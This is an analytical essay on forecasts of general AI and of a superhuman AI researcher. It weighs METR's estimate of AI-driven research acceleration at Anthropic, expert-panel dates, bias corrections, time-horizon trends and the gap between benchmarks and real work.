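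That evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The accompanying August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reported that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident.

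Outsiders cannot easily check the new evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

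The expert panel's dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under its demanding definition, general AI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A majority of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two answers, the chance of general AI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's work at Anthropic, so its forecasts may have changed since.

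### A correction that loses 36 points

The case for pushing these dates later rests on two records. When PredictionBook users forecast more than five years ahead, they expected about twice as many events as happened. Well-known predictions about AI, from Simon's in 1957 to carmakers' in the 2010s, mostly gave dates that were too early. A cautious reader might therefore correct for this bias by moving any AI timeline later.

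*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) fits a line that could be used to correct forecasts of general AI. For horizons beyond five years, its formula turns a 60% chance of general AI by some date into 41%. But it also turns the corresponding 40% chance of no general AI by that date into 23%, so the two corrected chances add up to 64% instead of 100%.

The table applies the formula to both sides of the panel's forecast, after allowing for the 20% chance that general AI does not arrive this century.

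| Date | General AI by then | Corrected | No general AI by then | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 6% | 80% | 58% |
| 2050 | 40% | 23% | 60% | 41% |
| 2065 | 60% | 41% | 40% | 23% |
| 2100 | 80% | 58% | 20% | 6% |

In every row, the corrected chances that general AI does and does not arrive add up to 64% instead of 100%. Correcting only the chance that it arrives would move the panel's 50% date from the late 2050s to the 2080s, while correcting only the chance that it does not would make the date earlier. Low forecasts still turn negative, so a 10% chance of general AI by 2032 becomes −2%. With Dillon's line for one to three years ahead, the horizon of a 2027 forecast, the two corrected chances add up to 70%.

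The line fails because it depends on which questions were asked as well as who answered them. On PredictionBook, "yes" usually meant that something striking would happen, and at long horizons it seldom did. The line would therefore correct a forecast towards less change if the question were "Will general AI exist by 2050?" but towards more change if it were "Will people still do most office work in 2050?"

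Halving the odds of general AI avoids the arithmetic problem, because it turns 60% into 43% and leaves 57% for the alternative. But the adjustment makes sense only if there is reason to think the forecaster made the same mistake as PredictionBook's users. Someone who began at 50% because general AI sounds plausible probably did, but someone who worked from measurements of AI progress may have made other mistakes, which could make the forecast too high or too low.

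The forecasters' own record is a better basis for a discount. The AI Futures Project first put measurable progress at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July 2026 the figure looked more like 75%. If the new forecast were too fast by the same proportion, a date at the end of 2027 would slip to the spring of 2028. Dillon's line, by comparison, adds decades to the panel's date. Even this delay of months may be too long, since Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

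### Forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts of AI ability have more often been too low than too high. The superforecasters of 2022, the researchers surveyed in 2023 and Metaculus users all expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred. The expert panel also expected too little progress on METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete at a success rate of 50% or 80%. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had occurred in less than three weeks.

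Forecasters can also revise too quickly. In January, Cotra forecast the time horizon at 50% success, which was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, METR's estimate for a newer model was 12 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but her January guess now looks about right.

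The stronger argument against discounting is that many timelines extrapolate a measured trend, which Simon and Minsky did not have. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If horizons kept doubling at that rate from 27 hours, models would complete tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) after about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. If the doubling time returned to the roughly seven months of 2019 to 2025, they would do so in mid-2030.

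METR's measurements are rough, but the errors examined so far have a modest effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which equals a little over four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but this remains untested.

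Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Models passed that easier range some time ago, so their recent doublings represent more progress than some of the early ones.

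A forecaster can trust the trend and still have little idea what date it implies, because the endpoint of the extrapolation is unclear. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. For this reason they began using other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers' work and how fast AI revenue is growing.

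### From benchmarks to real work

Sceptics reply that benchmark trends do not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues this using figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents doing research inside the companies. He converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks into METR-style horizons at 80% success. These were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model as of 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October.

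OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of some of these figures, describes uneven results, which it calls a "jagged frontier". According to Udinmwen's summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

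METR's newer tests show that benchmarks overstate AI's ability on work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the main training method behind recent gains, needs a way to check answers, and there is no quick way to check a choice of research direction. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean" and give prompt feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code.

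This evidence is good reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means AI can do a skilled person's three-day job. It is weaker evidence about when AI will be able to. If the horizon on real work also doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months, and a 133-fold gap means about two years.

The largest ratios also compare real work with a converted figure, 26.7 hours at 80% success, that METR did not measure. In November, METR's best measurement for public models was about the same length at only 50% success. In May, its measurement at 80% success was just over three hours. At the current growth rate, that would have reached about six and a half hours by September, about 32 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

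Real work also includes tasks that nobody could have finished, because the instructions were unclear or the experiment was hopeless. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks are. Naam lists this among the objections he received. Such tasks matter less at 50% success, where OpenAI's result of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

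The objection that the gap is widening is harder to answer. If AI improves more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, the delay grows every month and no fixed allowance will cover it. Naam's evidence for this covers four months at one company, which is too short a period to establish a trend, but some evidence on the other side also covers too short a period.

METR's assessment of Anthropic seems to avoid the problem, because it concerns the progress of a whole company rather than success on separate tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. However, part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models had been gaining about twice as fast as before on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Naam also relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google rather than Anthropic, which has released little. If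 Anthropic published its agents' success rates by task length, readers could see whether it is far ahead or whether its benchmark gains overstate what its agents do.

The sceptics' case is strongest on tasks that require judgment, because a company that dismissed all its researchers would need AI to choose what to study. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but improvement from a low level is weak evidence of when the models will be good enough. Even so, the podcaster Dwarkesh, who thought models were slow to become useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

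### Which past forecasts are most similar

How much to discount an AI timeline depends on which past forecasts it resembles. Statisticians call such a comparison group a *reference class*, and forecasts of general AI could belong to several.

| Reference class | Past record | Effect on an AI timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Named events | 45 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred "very likely" innovations arrived by 2000 | Later |
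| Information technologies | About 80% of the computing forecasts on the same list came true | Little change |
| Measured trends in cost or performance | Solar costs fell much faster than most models projected; experience curves erred about as much as their makers expected | Little change, or earlier, while the trend lasts |
| Large-scale adoption | World nuclear capacity in 2000 was a tenth of the forecast; solar capacity passed its 2030 forecast in 2016 | A much wider range, later where physical construction is slow |

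When Simon and Good wrote about general AI, it was only a named event, which they could describe but had nothing to extrapolate from. It now has features of all four classes. Test scores and task lengths are measured trends in an information technology, while replacing a profession is large-scale adoption. The last step, from long tasks to a machine that needs no human colleagues, is still a named event, and no trend gives a date for it.

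A forecaster can assess a trend separately from the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will complete month-long programming tasks by 2029, and a 50% chance that such an AI could also choose and judge research well enough to replace the researchers. Together these imply a 45% chance of a superhuman researcher by then. The record gives little reason to lower the 90%, which concerns a steady trend in computing, but more reason to question the 50%, which rests on an argument about what follows from the trend. Discounting the 45% by a fixed amount ignores this difference.

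Forecasts that extrapolate trends have also failed, as they did for American energy use, which depended on what people wanted to buy. The trend in AI depends partly on what companies will pay for computing power. When they graded *AI 2027*, Lifland and his co-author expected growth in computing and staff to slow. Automation of research could offset that slowdown, so AI timelines now depend heavily on METR's estimate.

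Robots are closer to the physical technologies on the old lists, and forecasts for those had the worst record. Metaculus's definition of general AI requires assembling a model car, while the panel's question covers only non-physical work. That alone is a reason to discount the Metaculus date more.

### Capability and economic effect

Many disagreements about timelines arise because forecasters are dating different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes, among others, the time until an AI system has a certain ability, the time until it affects the physical world and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. The superhuman researcher in the AI Futures forecast could exist inside one company while the rest of the economy looked much the same as before. The panel's definition of general AI requires it to be on sale at a tolerable price.

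Price alone could separate the two dates. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day to run coding agents. An AI that did one researcher's job at that price would pass the panel's test only if the researcher cost at least $4,600 a day.

The panel's answers suggest that economic effects do not always come later than capabilities, which is a reason not to discount forecasts of those effects more heavily. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. On average the experts gave a 70% chance of level 8 or higher, although their answers imply only about a 20% chance of general AI by 2039. They evidently expect systems well short of general AI to have very large effects. The growth of AI companies' revenue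 in 2025 is consistent with that.

Effects that need new buildings, new rules or changes in how organisations work arrive late, as happened with nuclear power and driverless cars. Someone planning for the loss of programming jobs can therefore use a date close to when AI can do the work. Planning for automated construction means adding years to that date, and the number of years will probably be the most uncertain part of the forecast.

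Dates that companies set for themselves need particular care. In September, OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. This meant a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Carmakers rarely met their dates, and OpenAI appears to have met this one, but it also defined the goal and judged the result. Two months later, its agents were finishing fewer than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. That is compatible with the announcement, because the definition does not say how often the intern must succeed. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but *Research acceleration* warns that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of researchers' activity.

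### Using the record

The record is more useful for checking how a forecaster reached a date than for correcting the date afterwards. An easy first check is to ask for the probability of change and, separately, the probability of continuity. Someone who gives a 60% chance of general AI by 2040 and, on another day, a 55% chance that people will still do most office work unaided in 2040 was probably swayed by the scenario each question described.

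A forecast's range matters as much as its median. The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish full distributions, update them every few months and say when they were wrong, yet they gave a probability under 4% to what METR estimated in November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that earlier in the year Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Each revision may have been reasonable, but the one in November suggests that the ranges had been too narrow. For a forecaster whose median is in the 2050s, a wider range adds probability to both earlier and later dates. For one whose median is next year, nearly all of the added probability must go to later dates, because little time remains before the median. A reader can therefore accept the 2027 forecast as a sensible best guess and still plan for 2035.

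Scores on short forecasts are of only limited help in choosing between these timelines. Forecasting one to three years ahead mostly requires extending a trend, guessing what companies will release and noticing when benchmark scores are near their maximum. The accuracy of a ten-year forecast also depends on whether the trend continues, whether the benchmark measured anything that mattered, what governments do and what unforeseen inventions appear. This helps explain why people with early and late timelines predicted benchmarks about equally well in AI Digest's survey.

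The newest timelines blur this division because a forecast about 2027 is short-range. Most evidence about ten-year horizons is of little use in judging it, and by early 2028 people will be able to check whether any AI company has stopped needing human researchers. But the forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, and in the same article they call for a pause in frontier AI development. If companies or governments take that advice, nobody will learn whether the forecast was too early.
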